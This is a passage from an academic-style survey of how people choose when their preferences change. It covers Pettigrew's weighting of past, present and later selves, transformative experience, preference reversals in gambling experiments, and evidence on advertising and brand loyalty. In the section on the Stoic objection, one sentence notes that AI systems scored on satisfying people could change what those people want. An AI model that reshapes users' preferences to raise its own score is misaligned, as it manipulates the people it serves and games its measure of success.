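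This explains why the wife might refuse, but it also weakens the young man's position, because if the middle-aged landowner is almost another person, the young socialist has in effect been giving away someone else's estate. Parfit thought that people are less bound by their past commitments when their psychological links to their past selves are weak.

### Ullmann-Margalit on big decisions

In *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed choices such as whether to marry, emigrate or leave a religion. She called a decision big if it will change the core of what a person wants, the person can't undo it and knows both of these things, and the rejected option will go on mattering to them. She thought such decisions are a problem for the usual theory of rational choice because the theory needs one set of preferences to compare the outcomes, and the person's preferences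 after the decision differ from those before it.

In one example, a man hesitates to have children because his friends all became boring after having them. He eventually has a child, becomes boring too, and is happy. It is hard to say whether he chose well, because his earlier and later selves would give different answers.

Isaacs (2020) proposes that people simply maximise expected utility using their present beliefs and utilities. By this rule, the man should not have had the child unless his preferences at the time favoured it. They might have, since people often want their later selves to be happy. But Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people are sometimes hostile to their later selves. Someone who values hard work might save less for retirement so that their older self can't afford to give up work and go fishing.

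According to Strohmaier and Messerli, Ullmann-Margalit proposed that people should consult their higher-order preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer. Pettigrew describes a man who values only serious things but wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. Spending time with a friend who has the balance right could bring about that change, so his higher-order preference gives him a reason to see more of the friend.

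Appealing to higher-order preferences helps less with the reluctant father. He didn't want to become someone who enjoyed a boring life, but once he became one, he apparently didn't mind. His higher-order preference had changed too, so we still have to decide whether to go by the earlier or the later one. Strohmaier and Messerli also question whether higher-order preferences deserve priority at all. For example, a woman may want to be the kind of person who loves settling down with a child, but be miserable once she settles down.

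Ullmann-Margalit noticed that people often avoid big decisions by drifting into a new life through small steps. The worker who lost most of her free evenings through two promotions drifted this way, and she never had to ask whether she wanted to become someone who didn't miss those evenings.

### Paul on experiences nobody can value in advance

Someone facing a big decision may not even know what her later preferences will be. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that some experiences change people's core preferences and also teach them something they could not have learned in any other way. Her main example is having a first child. The argument runs roughly as follows:

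1. Until a woman has a child, she can't know what having one will be like for her.
2. What it will be like is an essential part of how valuable it will be for her.
3. Therefore, she can't assign a utility to having a child.
4. Therefore, she can't work out whether having a child has a higher expected utility than not having one.

Paul's own solution is for the woman to ask instead whether she wants to discover what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer this without predicting whether she will enjoy being a parent. Strohmaier and Messerli find a tension between this solution and Paul's view that people make an authentic choice by imagining what each outcome would be like. A choice made for the sake of discovery doesn't involve imagining this.

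Critics have challenged the step from 1 to 3. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue that people can learn how good or bad an experience is without knowing what it feels like. Someone who has never broken a leg, for example, can find out from other people that it is very unpleasant. Pettigrew proposes treating the unknown utility like any other uncertainty. Suppose 40 per cent of parents who used to be like this woman value having children at 2, and the other 60 per cent value it at 4. Her expected utility from having a child is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, which she can compare with the utility of remaining childless. Paul replies that statistics about other parents aren't detailed enough to tell her how she will find parenthood, and that a decision based on them would not be authentic.

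Mathony and Messerli found that people mispredicted how experiences would affect their happiness roughly as often for ordinary experiences as for transformative ones. If that is right, either Paul's problem also affects many ordinary decisions or people can make transformative decisions despite it.

Other critics accept that the woman can't know what having a child will be like, but argue that she can still decide. Reuter and Messerli (2018) suppose that she gives a weight of 0.4 to her partner's wishes, 0.35 to money and 0.25 to the unknown experience. Her partner wants a child, and the financial considerations are evenly balanced, so each option gets half the weight for money, or 0.175. Even if the experience counts entirely against having a child, having one scores 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425. They also surveyed people and found that the experience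 often mattered too little to prevent a decision. Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) replied that people may give it a low weight because they can't assess it.

These replies make ignorance look manageable, but they don't solve Ullmann-Margalit's problem. A woman who knew exactly what being a parent would be like and how her preferences would change would still have to decide whether to go by her present preferences or her later ones.

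### Pettigrew's weighted average

Pettigrew's answer is to use both. He compares a person to a university, which stays in existence while its members come and go. The present self is like the chief executive, who decides on behalf of everyone who has belonged, belongs or will belong to the institution. For an option whose results are certain, the present self should calculate

value = w₁ × U(past) + w₂ × U(present) + w₃ × U(later)

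where each U is the utility that the self at that time gives to the life the option leads to, and the weights add up to 1. If she is unsure how things will turn out, she averages over the possibilities using her present probabilities. Pettigrew doesn't include earlier and later beliefs in the average, because he thinks reasonable present beliefs already take them into account.

He uses an average because he thinks a group's valuation should be no further than necessary from its members' valuations. If two selves value something at 4 and 9, any figure below 4 or above 9 is needlessly far from both.

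Suppose a woman is deciding whether to emigrate. At present she would rather stay, but she expects to grow attached to wherever she lives.

| | Value of staying | Value of moving |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 6 | 4 |
| Later self, if she stays | 6 | 2 |
| Later self, if she moves | 3 | 9 |

By her present utilities she should stay, since 6 is more than 4. Now leave her past selves out and let w be the weight on her present self. The two options are worth

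staying: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

moving: 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

With equal weights, moving is worth 6.5 and staying 6, so she should move. Moving wins whenever w is below 0.6.

She will approve of whichever choice she makes, by 9 to 3 if she moves and by 6 to 2 if she stays, so her later approval, like the coffee drinker's, can't settle the question. In *Nudging for changing selves* (2022), Pettigrew discusses the same worry, which L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein raised about governments that steer people towards choices that change their values.

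Pettigrew's example of a woman who wants a baby shows how badly people can go wrong by reasoning that they will be glad they did something. She has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. She expects to love whichever child she has and to be glad she had that one. Suppose she would assign either outcome a utility of 10 afterwards, but now assigns 2 to conceiving immediately and 8 to waiting. Because the later utilities are equal, giving any weight to her present utilities favours waiting.

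Pettigrew's rule leaves out how a later self values the life she didn't lead, so the 3 and the 2 in the emigrant's table don't affect the result. If the 3 were a 12, she would wish after moving that she had stayed, but with equal weights, moving would still score higher under the rule. Pettigrew defends this with a choice between two menus. The first offers lemon sorbet, along with a pill that makes people love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second offers chocolate ice cream, along with a pill that makes people hate both, chocolate slightly less. Diners will prefer chocolate whichever menu they choose, but they should clearly choose the first, because they will love what they get.

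A more serious difficulty is that the emigrant's present utilities may already include her concern for her later self. She may value moving at 4 rather than 1 because she knows she will come to like it. If so, adding the later self's 9 counts the same satisfaction twice. To use the rule properly, she has to work out what moving is worth to her apart from this concern, which people may find hard.

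### Where the weights come from

The emigrant's choice depends on whether the weight w is above or below 0.6. Pettigrew thinks there are very few rational limits on the weights, but he suggests three considerations, all inspired by Parfit. People may give more weight to a self whose sacrifices now benefit them, to a self with whom they share many memories and beliefs, and to a self whose values are close to their present ones.

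Many philosophers think past values should count for nothing. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Pettigrew replies that it is reasonable for a young woman to consider what her late grandmother wanted for her if the grandmother gave up a great deal for her education. He thinks the same holds for what one's past self wanted. Suppose the emigrant spent years saving to live abroad, when she valued moving at 10 and staying at 0. If she gives 0.7 of the weight to her present self and 0.3 to her later self, staying wins by 6 to 5.5. If she transfers 0.1 of the weight from her later self to her past self, moving wins by 5.6 to 5.4.

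In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (2022), Susanne Burri objects that a rule with such flexible weights gives people little guidance. She discusses Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign, because his present values deserve more weight than those of his distant future self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit to the portraits. Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better. Pettigrew's rule allows either weighting, so Fernanda can't use it to decide between them.

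The weights also change over time. The young nobleman gives most weight to his current ideals, and thirty years later, as a landowner, he gives most weight to the ideals he holds then. Both selves can follow Pettigrew's rule and still disagree about the land, so the young man has as much reason as ever to bind his older self. He could avoid this by giving every self the same fixed weight throughout his life, but Pettigrew thinks people who had to do this might feel alienated from their own decisions. Pettigrew accepts that people whose weights change may shift in their preferences and that others could exploit them, but he denies that this makes them irrational.

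Weighting each set of values by how long a person holds it raises a different problem. Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, imagines a man who has an artist's values for thirty years and then a banker's for ten. If we judged the banker's welfare by an average weighted this way, we would have to say that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, though he sees no value in them. Voorhoeve is asking how society should measure people's welfare, but the problem may also arise when people make their own choices, since the banker might well wonder why he should attend the classes.

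### Comparing utilities between selves

Pettigrew's rule also requires that a 9 from the later self mean more than a 6 from the present self. The usual way of measuring utility doesn't guarantee this. Economists measure how much a person wants something by the risks she would take to get it, which leaves them free to choose the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. We could halve both of the mover's utilities, to 4.5 and 1.5, without misrepresenting any choice she would make. But with equal weights, moving would then be worth only 4.25, and the emigrant should stay. Subtracting 2 from both utilities instead would make moving worth 5.5, which also reverses the result.

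One suggestion is to give every self's worst outcome a utility of 0 and her best outcome a utility of 1. Pettigrew objects that a man who kept imagining worse tortures would then get more utility from a lemon ice cream, because its distance from the worst outcome would have grown. He also considers looking for things that a person values equally before and after the change, such as flavours of ice cream. But the emigrant compares whole lives, and she will value any life abroad more after she has moved, regardless of which flavours it includes.

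Pettigrew settles on comparing differences in utility. The emigrant might judge that she would value moving more after she had moved, and that the increase would equal the gap she now sees between moving and the best life she can imagine at home. If that life has a utility of 9 for her now, moving would have a utility of 9 for her once she had moved. A second judgement of the same kind would fix the rest of her later utility scale.

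This method is reasonable for someone who can remember her old values and feel her new ones. The emigrant has to use it before she has the new ones, so Paul's doubts about imagining a changed life apply again. Even after the move, she might not remember her old values well. Strohmaier and Messerli point out that people often remember that an experience was painful without remembering how the pain felt.

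### Becoming easily pleased

If people can raise their score by changing what they want, they may do better by lowering their standards than by improving their lives. Pettigrew calls this the Stoic objection. He imagines someone in an oppressive society who can either campaign for reform or learn to value things as they are. Suppose she has always valued a reformed society at 6 and the present one at 4. If she gives equal weight to one past, one present and one later self, reform is worth 6. Adjusting is worth (4 + 4 + k)/3, where k is how much she would come to value the present society, so under this rule she should adjust if k is more than 10. The same problem arises for AI systems that are scored on how well they satisfy people and can change what those people want.

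Pettigrew finds this conclusion intolerable. A rule that gave no weight to later selves with impermissible values would avoid it, but wouldn't cover people who sell out by giving up harmless ideals for others they can satisfy more easily. This is his main reason for giving less weight to selves whose values are further from the present ones. But the weight has to fall quickly enough. For reform to win, the adjusted self's weight must be below about 0.29 if she values the present society at 11, and below 0.02 if she values it at 104.

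According to Voorhoeve, one reason to want some protection of this kind is that someone who ranked possible preferences only by how easily she could satisfy them would not be committed to any cause or person. Being committed to art, for example, includes wanting to go on caring about it.

But the same protection makes it harder to justify changes that people might have good reason to welcome. The emigrant's values will change more if she moves than if she stays, so her later self abroad should get less weight. If that weight falls below 0.4, she should stay, as her present preferences already recommended. The rule also creates a problem for people trying to acquire values they don't yet have, whom the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspirants. A bigot who would become more tolerant if he moved to a mixed neighbourhood would have to give his tolerant later self very little weight. He could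 correct for this by giving extra weight to morally better values, as Burri suggests, but he would first have to recognise that tolerance is better.

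## The view that goals take shape in the course of acting

The philosopher John Dewey, the organisation theorist James March and the economist Herbert Simon all thought that a person starts with some goals, many of them vague, and works out the rest while finding out what is possible and trying some of it. They doubted that people begin a decision like Pettigrew's emigrant, who can put a number on each life open to her, both for the person she is now and for the person she would become. On their view, the prospective student arrives at the 20 and the −10 in the course of deciding about university, partly by reading about the courses, visiting the place and filling in the form.

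### Dewey, March and Simon

Dewey used the term "end-in-view" for a result that people foresee and use to direct what they are doing now. According to Kanwal and Tran's summary in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), Dewey held that such goals are provisional, emerge during action, and change as people see the results. One of his examples in *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922) is target practice. People were already shooting and throwing things, and they set up targets to give the activity more purpose. Once a target is up, it guides where they aim and what equipment they look for, and when they can hit it every time, they will probably want a harder one.

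Dewey also denied that people can value an end without considering the means. In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), he discussed Charles Lamb's comic story about villagers who discover roast pork when a house burns down with pigs inside, then burn down a house whenever they want more. Dewey pointed out that this would not be absurd if the value of pork had nothing to do with how people get it. A decision theorist can reply that the villagers are choosing between "pork and no house" and "a house and no pork", and that a fixed ranking of these options covers the case. Dewey's position challenges the standard theory only if people have no such ranking until they face the choice.

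March opened *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice* (1978) with a student's question about whether the procedures of decision theory might make people's decisions worse. He had answered that theorems prove the procedures superior when people describe their situation correctly, and that clients are willing to pay for them, but he conceded that the question was more reasonable than his answer. A person making a choice has to guess both what will happen and how she will feel about it when it does. Theorists had studied the first guess closely but usually treated the second as easy.

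March thought that ordinary people handle the second guess more sensibly than the theory allows. They often leave their aims vague on purpose, and they do things partly to find out what they like. In *The Technology of Foolishness*, he questioned three assumptions: that purposes exist before choices, that people should act consistently, and that calculating consequences is better than relying on intuition or tradition. He suggested that people sometimes suspend these rules and treat their goals as hypotheses. For example, a retired clerk might join a choir because a neighbour asks him, though he has no particular wish to sing. By the winter he wants to get through a requiem without losing his place, so he looks for a singing teacher, an option he would not have noticed in the summer.

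Simon used the example of oil painting in *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Each patch of paint changes the pattern on the canvas, the pattern gives the painter a new idea of what the picture could become, and the painter uses that idea to decide where the next patch goes. Simon thought that designing something over many years, such as a city, is similar. Successors will start from what the earlier designers finished and will want other things, so he advised designers to avoid irreversible commitments. He called this way of working designing without final goals, though the painter has a goal at every stage.

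There is some evidence that goals and options influence each other. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) reviews findings that people's goals affect which situational features, actions and outcomes they represent when they learn. In the other direction, Brooks writes in *Environmental Decision Making* that people may not be conscious of a goal until an analysis shows that a plan they favour would threaten it. The analysis may also reveal options nobody had considered. He discusses a proposed dam at Tocks Island on the Delaware, which environmentalists opposed partly because the river was the last free-flowing one in the industrial East of the United States. But someone who first notices that she values a wild river when engineers propose to dam it may have valued it all along.

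### Choosing a bet and putting a price on it

Psychologists have looked for more direct evidence that people construct preferences while answering questions about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, ran three experiments with 261 male undergraduates. They offered pairs of bets in which one, the P bet, gave a higher probability of winning and the other, the $ bet, gave more to win. The two bets in one of their pairs were worth almost the same on average:

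| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of winning $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of winning $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

In the largest experiment, 173 students chose one bet from each of six pairs. Later they considered the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Of these students, 127 (73 per cent) put a higher price on the $ bet in every pair where they had chosen the P bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

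Suppose a student chooses the P bet but asks $3.80 for it and $5 for the $ bet. If those prices are what the bets are worth to him, he prefers the $ bet, because he prefers $5 to $3.80. But he chose the P bet, so no single ranking of the bets and sums of money fits both his choice and his prices.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attributed the reversals to how people handle the two tasks. People setting a price start with the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss. They usually adjust too little, so the $16 keeps the price of the $ bet high. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the amount to win influences them less.

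In most of the experiments the students earned an hourly wage regardless of their answers, so they had little reason to think hard. But the reversals also appeared when students played the bets for real. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the experiment with casino patrons in Las Vegas and found reversals again, with bets that favoured the player and bets that did not. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding but confirmed it.

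### Noise, bias or construction

Stable preferences could still produce unstable answers if psychologists measure them badly. Suppose a student really prefers the P bet but slips one time in five, both when choosing and when pricing. He will choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 per cent of the time, and choose the $ bet but put a higher price on the P bet 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent of the time. Such slips produce equal numbers of reversals in each direction, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's students nearly all erred in the same direction.

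Noise in the prices can't explain why 127 of 173 students reversed every time. Pricing may be harder than choosing, which would make the prices noisier and reversals more common in one direction than the other. But a student who set prices completely at random would price the $ bet higher only half the time, so if he had chosen the P bet in three pairs, he would reverse all three only one time in eight. Studies that put the same question to the same people again show how much noise there is in other kinds of answers.

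A better defence of stable preferences is that one of the two methods is biased. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman concluded in 1990 that most reversals occur because people overprice the $ bet. On this reading, the student prefers the P bet and overstates what the $ bet is worth to him. Those who think people construct their preferences can reply that choosing is also biased, towards the likelier win, so it is arbitrary to call his choice his real preference and his price a mistake.

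The experiment supports a narrower claim than Dewey's. The students all wanted to win money and avoid losing it, and nothing suggests that they acquired those goals in the laboratory. But they seem to have lacked a settled view of how much extra money would make up for a lower chance of winning. People could have such gaps in their preferences and still have known for years what they want from life.

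People may instead already have tastes that they have to discover. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, point out that people who learn their tastes only through experience may never learn some of them, because trying new things is costly. On their account, the clerk would have liked singing at any time in the past forty years, and he lost something by not finding out. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, report that most researchers favour a middle position, in which consumers construct their preferences when they are new to something and have more stable ones later.

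The clerk's liking for choirs would become steadier with practice whether he had discovered it or built it up, so growing stability doesn't show which account is right. The two accounts differ about what would have happened if the neighbour had invited him to play chess instead. If his taste for singing is fixed, he would have enjoyed the choir just as much had he joined a few years later, but if he builds his tastes as he goes, those years of chess might have left him with no interest in choirs.

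### Dietrich and List's model

A new option can also change what someone wants without telling him anything new. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, suppose that people rank options by their properties, and that only some properties motivate a person at any one time. They call these properties "motivationally salient", and the set of them, M, is the person's motivational state. The person also has a weighing relation, written ≥ here, which ranks combinations of properties. In state M, he likes option x at least as much as option y exactly when

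{properties in M that x has} ≥ {properties in M that y has}

M can change from one situation to the next, while the weighing relation stays the same. In their example, the options are cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither, and the agent's weighing relation is

{sweet, healthy} > {healthy} > {sweet} > { }

where { } means that the cake has none of the salient properties.

Suppose a man with this weighing relation goes to a café that sells chocolate cake, which is sweet, and rye cake, which is healthy. He is thinking only about sweetness, so he prefers the chocolate cake. The café then adds a sausage roll, which is neither sweet nor healthy, and labels it with its fat content. The label makes him think about health.

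| Option | Salient properties when he thinks only of sweetness | Salient properties when he also thinks of health |
|---|---|---|
| Chocolate cake | {sweet} | {sweet} |
| Rye cake | { } | {healthy} |
| Sausage roll | Not on sale | { } |
| His ranking | Chocolate cake, rye cake | Rye cake, chocolate cake, sausage roll |

He ranks the sausage roll last, but adding it to the options has reversed his ranking of the two cakes. He already knew that rye cake was healthier, so he has learned nothing about either cake. The buyer who changed her mind about a flat when four more in the building came up for sale, by contrast, had learned something about the flat.

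Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, allow the menu to determine M in this way. They also describe a case in which a new option makes someone forget about a property. A guest called William politely takes a small apple when there are two, and leaves a big banana because it is the last one. When his host adds a chocolate-covered pear, the smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. Sen's dinner guest, who left the last apple, differs from William in their framework because politeness always matters to her, and the menu determines only whether taking an apple is polite.

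A theorist who can assign motives freely could explain any choice afterwards. Stigler and Becker's critics raised a similar objection to unseen commodities. To prevent this, Dietrich and List require that if two situations have the same general features, such as whether chocolate is on offer, the same properties must be salient in both. Even a loose assumption about motives can be tested. If no more than three properties are ever salient at once, a cake can have only 2³ = 8 combinations of them, so a person who ranks nine cakes at nine different levels refutes the assumption.

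Dietrich and List also prove that one weighing relation can account for a person's preferences in every state exactly when two conditions hold. The person must be indifferent between options that share all their salient properties, and his ranking of two options must not change when a property that neither has becomes salient. The theorem assumes that if two motivational states are possible for him, so is the state containing only the properties they share. In the café, thinking about health may reverse the man's ranking of the two cakes, because one is healthy, but it can't change his ranking of the chocolate cake and the sausage roll, neither of which is healthy.

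Dietrich and List argue against an explanation an economist might offer, that the man changed his mind because he learned something. They say people don't normally lose information once they have it. If the café runs out of sausage rolls and the man goes back to chocolate cake, he has not forgotten which cake is healthier.

The model only partly fits Dewey's view. It explains how options can activate a concern, but not how someone acquires one he has never had. The weighing relation already ranks health against sweetness before the man has thought about health. Dietrich and List accept that an economist could treat this relation as a stable preference over options as the man perceives them, and Stigler and Becker would then have little to object to.

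### Aspiration

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, mention a person who gives up racist preferences after befriending a new neighbour. In their terms, some features of people have gained or lost the power to motivate this person, who need not have wanted the change. The philosopher Agnes Callard is more interested in people who work to change what motivates them.

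In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard describes a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to value classical music. The symphonies bore her, so she promises herself chocolate for staying awake. If she only wanted a good grade, she could stop listening after the exam, and if she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the chocolate. Callard calls her reason for listening "proleptic". The student acts on her slight grasp of the music's value, which she regards as a poor substitute for the grasp she hopes to have. An aspirant changes gradually, and each piece she learns to follow gives her a better idea of what she is trying to learn, whereas Paul's transformative experiences can seem like leaps into the unknown.

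Stigler and Becker would say that the student has always wanted music appreciation and is investing in the skill to produce it. Callard's distinction between aspiration and ambition suggests a reply. An ambitious person thinks he already understands the value of what he pursues, such as wealth, and lacks only the means to get it. The student can't yet say what is good about what she is after, so it would be odd to credit her with a settled taste for it.

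### Whether a new goal is an improvement

If people form their goals while acting, it is hard to see how they could tell progress from drift. Suppose the neighbour had taken the clerk to a betting shop instead of a choir. By the winter he might care as much about horses as he now does about the requiem, and in either case he would say he had found something worth doing. He can't judge either result by his original goal if he didn't have one. The couple who gave up on the sea might also say they had found out what they like. March's advice to treat goals as hypotheses doesn't help unless it is clear what would refute one.

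Dewey answered that people revise their goals because something has gone wrong, and that they can judge a new goal by whether it fixes the problem. The clerk's problem was that his evenings were empty. Singing and betting both fill them, but singing costs little and betting uses up the rent. This test relies on his wish to keep his flat, which he may reconsider another time but holds fixed for now. He needs some settled goals to judge a new one, but he doesn't need a complete set.

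The test is less convincing for the couple. They were unhappy because they wanted to live by the sea and couldn't, and once they stop wanting to, that unhappiness is gone. Dewey insisted that the situation has to improve, not only people's feelings about it, so he could say that the couple still can't live by the sea. But then somebody has to decide that this is bad for people who no longer mind, and von Weizsäcker wanted economists to avoid that kind of judgement.

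Simon's advice about keeping options open suggests another way to judge a new goal, by how free it leaves a person to have new experiences and change course again. This standard favours the choir over an addiction. But Simon brings it in from outside the process by which goals take shape, and it counts against having children or making any other lasting commitment.

Callard looks for the standard at the end of the process. The music student may call her present taste defective because she is trying to see things as she will when she understands music better. But a charlatan's student will also come to approve of what he teaches. A defender of Callard can reply that the music student can check her progress along the way. After a few months she can hear a theme return in a different key, which she couldn't do before, and the theme is there whether she likes it or not. That is good evidence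 that she is learning to listen, though she could hear every theme and still wonder whether the symphony was worth hearing.

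## Does exposure change what people want, or only what they know?

Someone who joins a choir, moves to another region or sees the same advertisement every evening learns something, and may also come to want something new. These two possibilities lead to different predictions. Bagwell points out that consumers with fixed preferences over products and perfect information about prices and quality would have no reason to respond to advertising. If exposure only informs people, experts should ignore it, and people with different pasts should behave alike once they know the same facts.

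Stigler and Becker also accept that exposure can build consumption capital, such as a trained ear. Skill takes time to acquire, so on their view differences between people could last for some years after they learn about their options, but should shrink as newcomers practise. If exposure changes wants themselves, the differences could last indefinitely, and experts would differ too.

Galbraith's dependence effect requires producers to create demand for a whole kind of good, not just for one brand of it. A campaign that moves buyers from one brand of aspirin to another leaves them wanting as much aspirin as before. Alfred Marshall called such advertising "combative" because it mostly takes customers from rivals. Researchers who study advertising more often measure the sales of single brands than the total demand for a kind of good.

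### Experts and headache pills

In 2013 the American pharmacy chain CVS charged $6.29 for a hundred Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for a hundred of its own, with the same active ingredient and dose. In *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues (2015) investigated who pays the difference. They combined American households' shopping records from 2004 to 2011 with a survey asking shoppers to name the active ingredients in well-known headache remedies. The average respondent got 59 per cent right, and pharmacists got 89 per cent.

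Pharmacists bought national-brand headache pills 9 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the average shopper. Among people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain in the same area and quarter, those who could name every ingredient were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. Chefs were also less likely to buy national brands of salt, sugar and baking soda. Knowing about headache pills didn't predict buying store-brand salt, which makes it hard to argue that well-informed shoppers simply dislike brands.

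If years of advertising had given Americans a lasting desire for Bayer, pharmacists should have it too, since they see the same commercials. The result also counts against Becker and Murphy's idea that advertising makes the product itself worth more, at least for aspirin, because any comfort or prestige it adds should be worth about as much to a pharmacist as to anyone else. The simplest explanation is that many other buyers overestimate what the brand does for them.

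This reasoning assumes that a brand gives informed and uninformed people the same real benefit, which Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge could be wrong. If believing in Bayer makes it relieve headaches better, a pharmacist's training has removed a benefit that other people still get.

Knowledge affects brand choice much less for food and drink than for health products. Across 50 kinds of health product, being a pharmacist or physician reduced the chance of buying the national brand by about a quarter on average. Across 241 kinds of food and drink, being a chef reduced it by 2 per cent, and in 93 of them chefs were estimated to be more likely to buy the national brand. So for most food and drink, false beliefs explain little of what people pay for brands. The branded products may taste better, or chefs may have become attached to the brands like everyone else.

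### Television advertising for 288 brands

Firms tend to advertise where and when they expect to sell a lot, so high sales after a campaign don't show that the campaign worked. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) addresses this problem by using the way American stations sell airtime. Advertisers buy up to 80 per cent of it well in advance, often in bulk, and fit their remaining advertisements into whatever slots they can find, so the exact week in which a brand's advertisements appear in a particular city is partly accidental. For each of 288 brands of packaged goods, the paper compares sales in the same stores after more and less advertising, allowing for prices, seasons and national trends.

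On average, 1 per cent more advertising raised a brand's sales by 0.023 per cent, including effects up to a year later. A brand that sells 100,000 packets a week would sell about 230 more with 10 per cent more advertising. For two thirds of the brands, the estimated effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For more than 80 per cent, a little extra advertising cost more than it earned.

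Reviews of earlier published studies had put the average effect above 0.15, perhaps partly because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published. Experiments in the 1980s that randomly varied which advertisements cable households received are a better comparison. Leonard Lodish and colleagues summarised them in 1995 and reported an average effect of 0.05 for established products.

These small effects fit Rothbard's view that firms can't create whatever demand they need. They don't show how people came to want breakfast cereal or shampoo. Most viewers had been seeing advertisements for such things since childhood, and a change in this year's advertising schedule can't undo that exposure. The results also don't support the view that advertising changes what people know rather than what they want, because a campaign can fail to inform people as easily as it can fail to persuade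 them.

A brand's own sales are also a poor measure of how much the whole category grows. Of the 230 extra packets, 200 might replace purchases of rival brands, in which case the category grows by only 30. Or the advertisements might also remind people to buy rival brands, and the category might grow by 400.

### Bans on tobacco advertising

Governments that ban tobacco advertising expect it to create demand for cigarettes in general, so their bans come closer to testing Galbraith's claim. In *Advertising bans*, Motta (1997) explains why the results are hard to interpret. Let Q be the total quantity sold, A the amount of advertising and p the price. In simplified form,

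dQ/dA = ∂Q/∂A + (∂Q/∂p) × (∂p/∂A)

The first term is the expansion effect, the extra demand that advertising creates at a given price. The second is the price effect. If advertising makes smokers loyal to particular brands, companies can charge more, and higher prices reduce smoking.

Suppose a town buys 1,000 packets of cigarettes a week at $5 each, and would buy 30 fewer at that price without advertising. After an advertising ban, the companies can no longer compete on image, so they cut the price to $4.50, which adds 40 packets. The town now buys 1,010 packets a week, so smoking has risen even though advertising was creating demand for 30.

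Something like this may have happened in the United States, which banned cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971. Motta cites two studies that found smoking increased as a result, and one that did not. Broadcasters had been required to give anti-smoking groups roughly a third as much time as cigarette advertisers, and that requirement lapsed when the advertisements stopped. James Hamilton estimated in 1972 that the anti-smoking messages had done more to reduce smoking than the advertisements had done to increase it. In a study of rich countries from 1964 to 1990, Michael Stewart found that consumption was slightly higher in the six that had introduced bans, but the difference was not statistically significant.

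Motta found very little evidence that advertising increased total demand for tobacco, which weighs against the view that most smokers smoke because of advertising. But a partial ban lets companies spend the money on other media, and many countries have since banned nearly all tobacco advertising, so the older results are a poor guide to these broader bans. A ban also can't remove wants that earlier advertising created. If advertising does create lasting wants, the effect of a ban should be clearest among people who grew up after it.

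Even a clear fall in smoking at constant prices would not show whether the advertisements had made people want cigarettes or had made smoking seem less dangerous than it is.

### What people keep buying after they move

People who move to another region find the same products, prices and commercials as their new neighbours. If they still buy different things from those neighbours, the reason is probably their past. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012) applied this idea to packaged goods in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, using data on what Americans bought and where they had lived. They concluded that brand preferences are highly persistent and explain 40 per cent of the geographic variation in brands' market shares.

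So current prices, advertising and availability can't explain all of the variation. Ignorance is a weaker explanation than it was for aspirin, because a newcomer can try the local coffee for a few dollars. But a family happy with its usual coffee has little reason to try others, and may never learn that it would prefer the local one. The habit could also reflect a palate trained on one flavour, which Stigler and Becker would count as consumption capital. These are preferences between brands, so they don't show that anyone drinks more coffee.

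Regions of India differ in the kinds of food they eat. In 1987–88, households in West Bengal spent 48 per cent of their food budget on rice and 5 per cent on wheat. Households in Rajasthan, where prices were similar, spent 1 per cent on rice and 30 per cent on wheat. The Bengali households would have got 23 per cent more calories if they had divided their spending on the two grains as Rajasthanis did, at a time when about half of West Bengal's young children were underweight.

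*Trade, Tastes and Nutrition in India* (Atkin 2012) proposed that children eat whatever grows well locally, because it is cheap, and prefer it as adults. To test this, Atkin measured a region's tastes as the part of its food spending that current prices, total food spending and household characteristics don't explain. In surveys from 1983 to 2005, regions where a food had been expensive in the past had weaker tastes for it. Farmers may plant what local people already like, so Atkin also used rainfall, temperature and altitude to predict which crops suited each region. If a region had 10 percentage points more of its cropland suited to a staple, its households spent about 12 percentage points more of their staple-food budget on it than prices and incomes would predict.

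This is good evidence that what people could get in the past affects what they choose now, but it doesn't show that their wants changed. Atkin notes that the model is mathematically equivalent to one in which tastes are fixed and families pass down recipes. A Bengali household might have the same tastes as a Rajasthani one but be better at cooking rice.

### Ignorance, recipes and tastes

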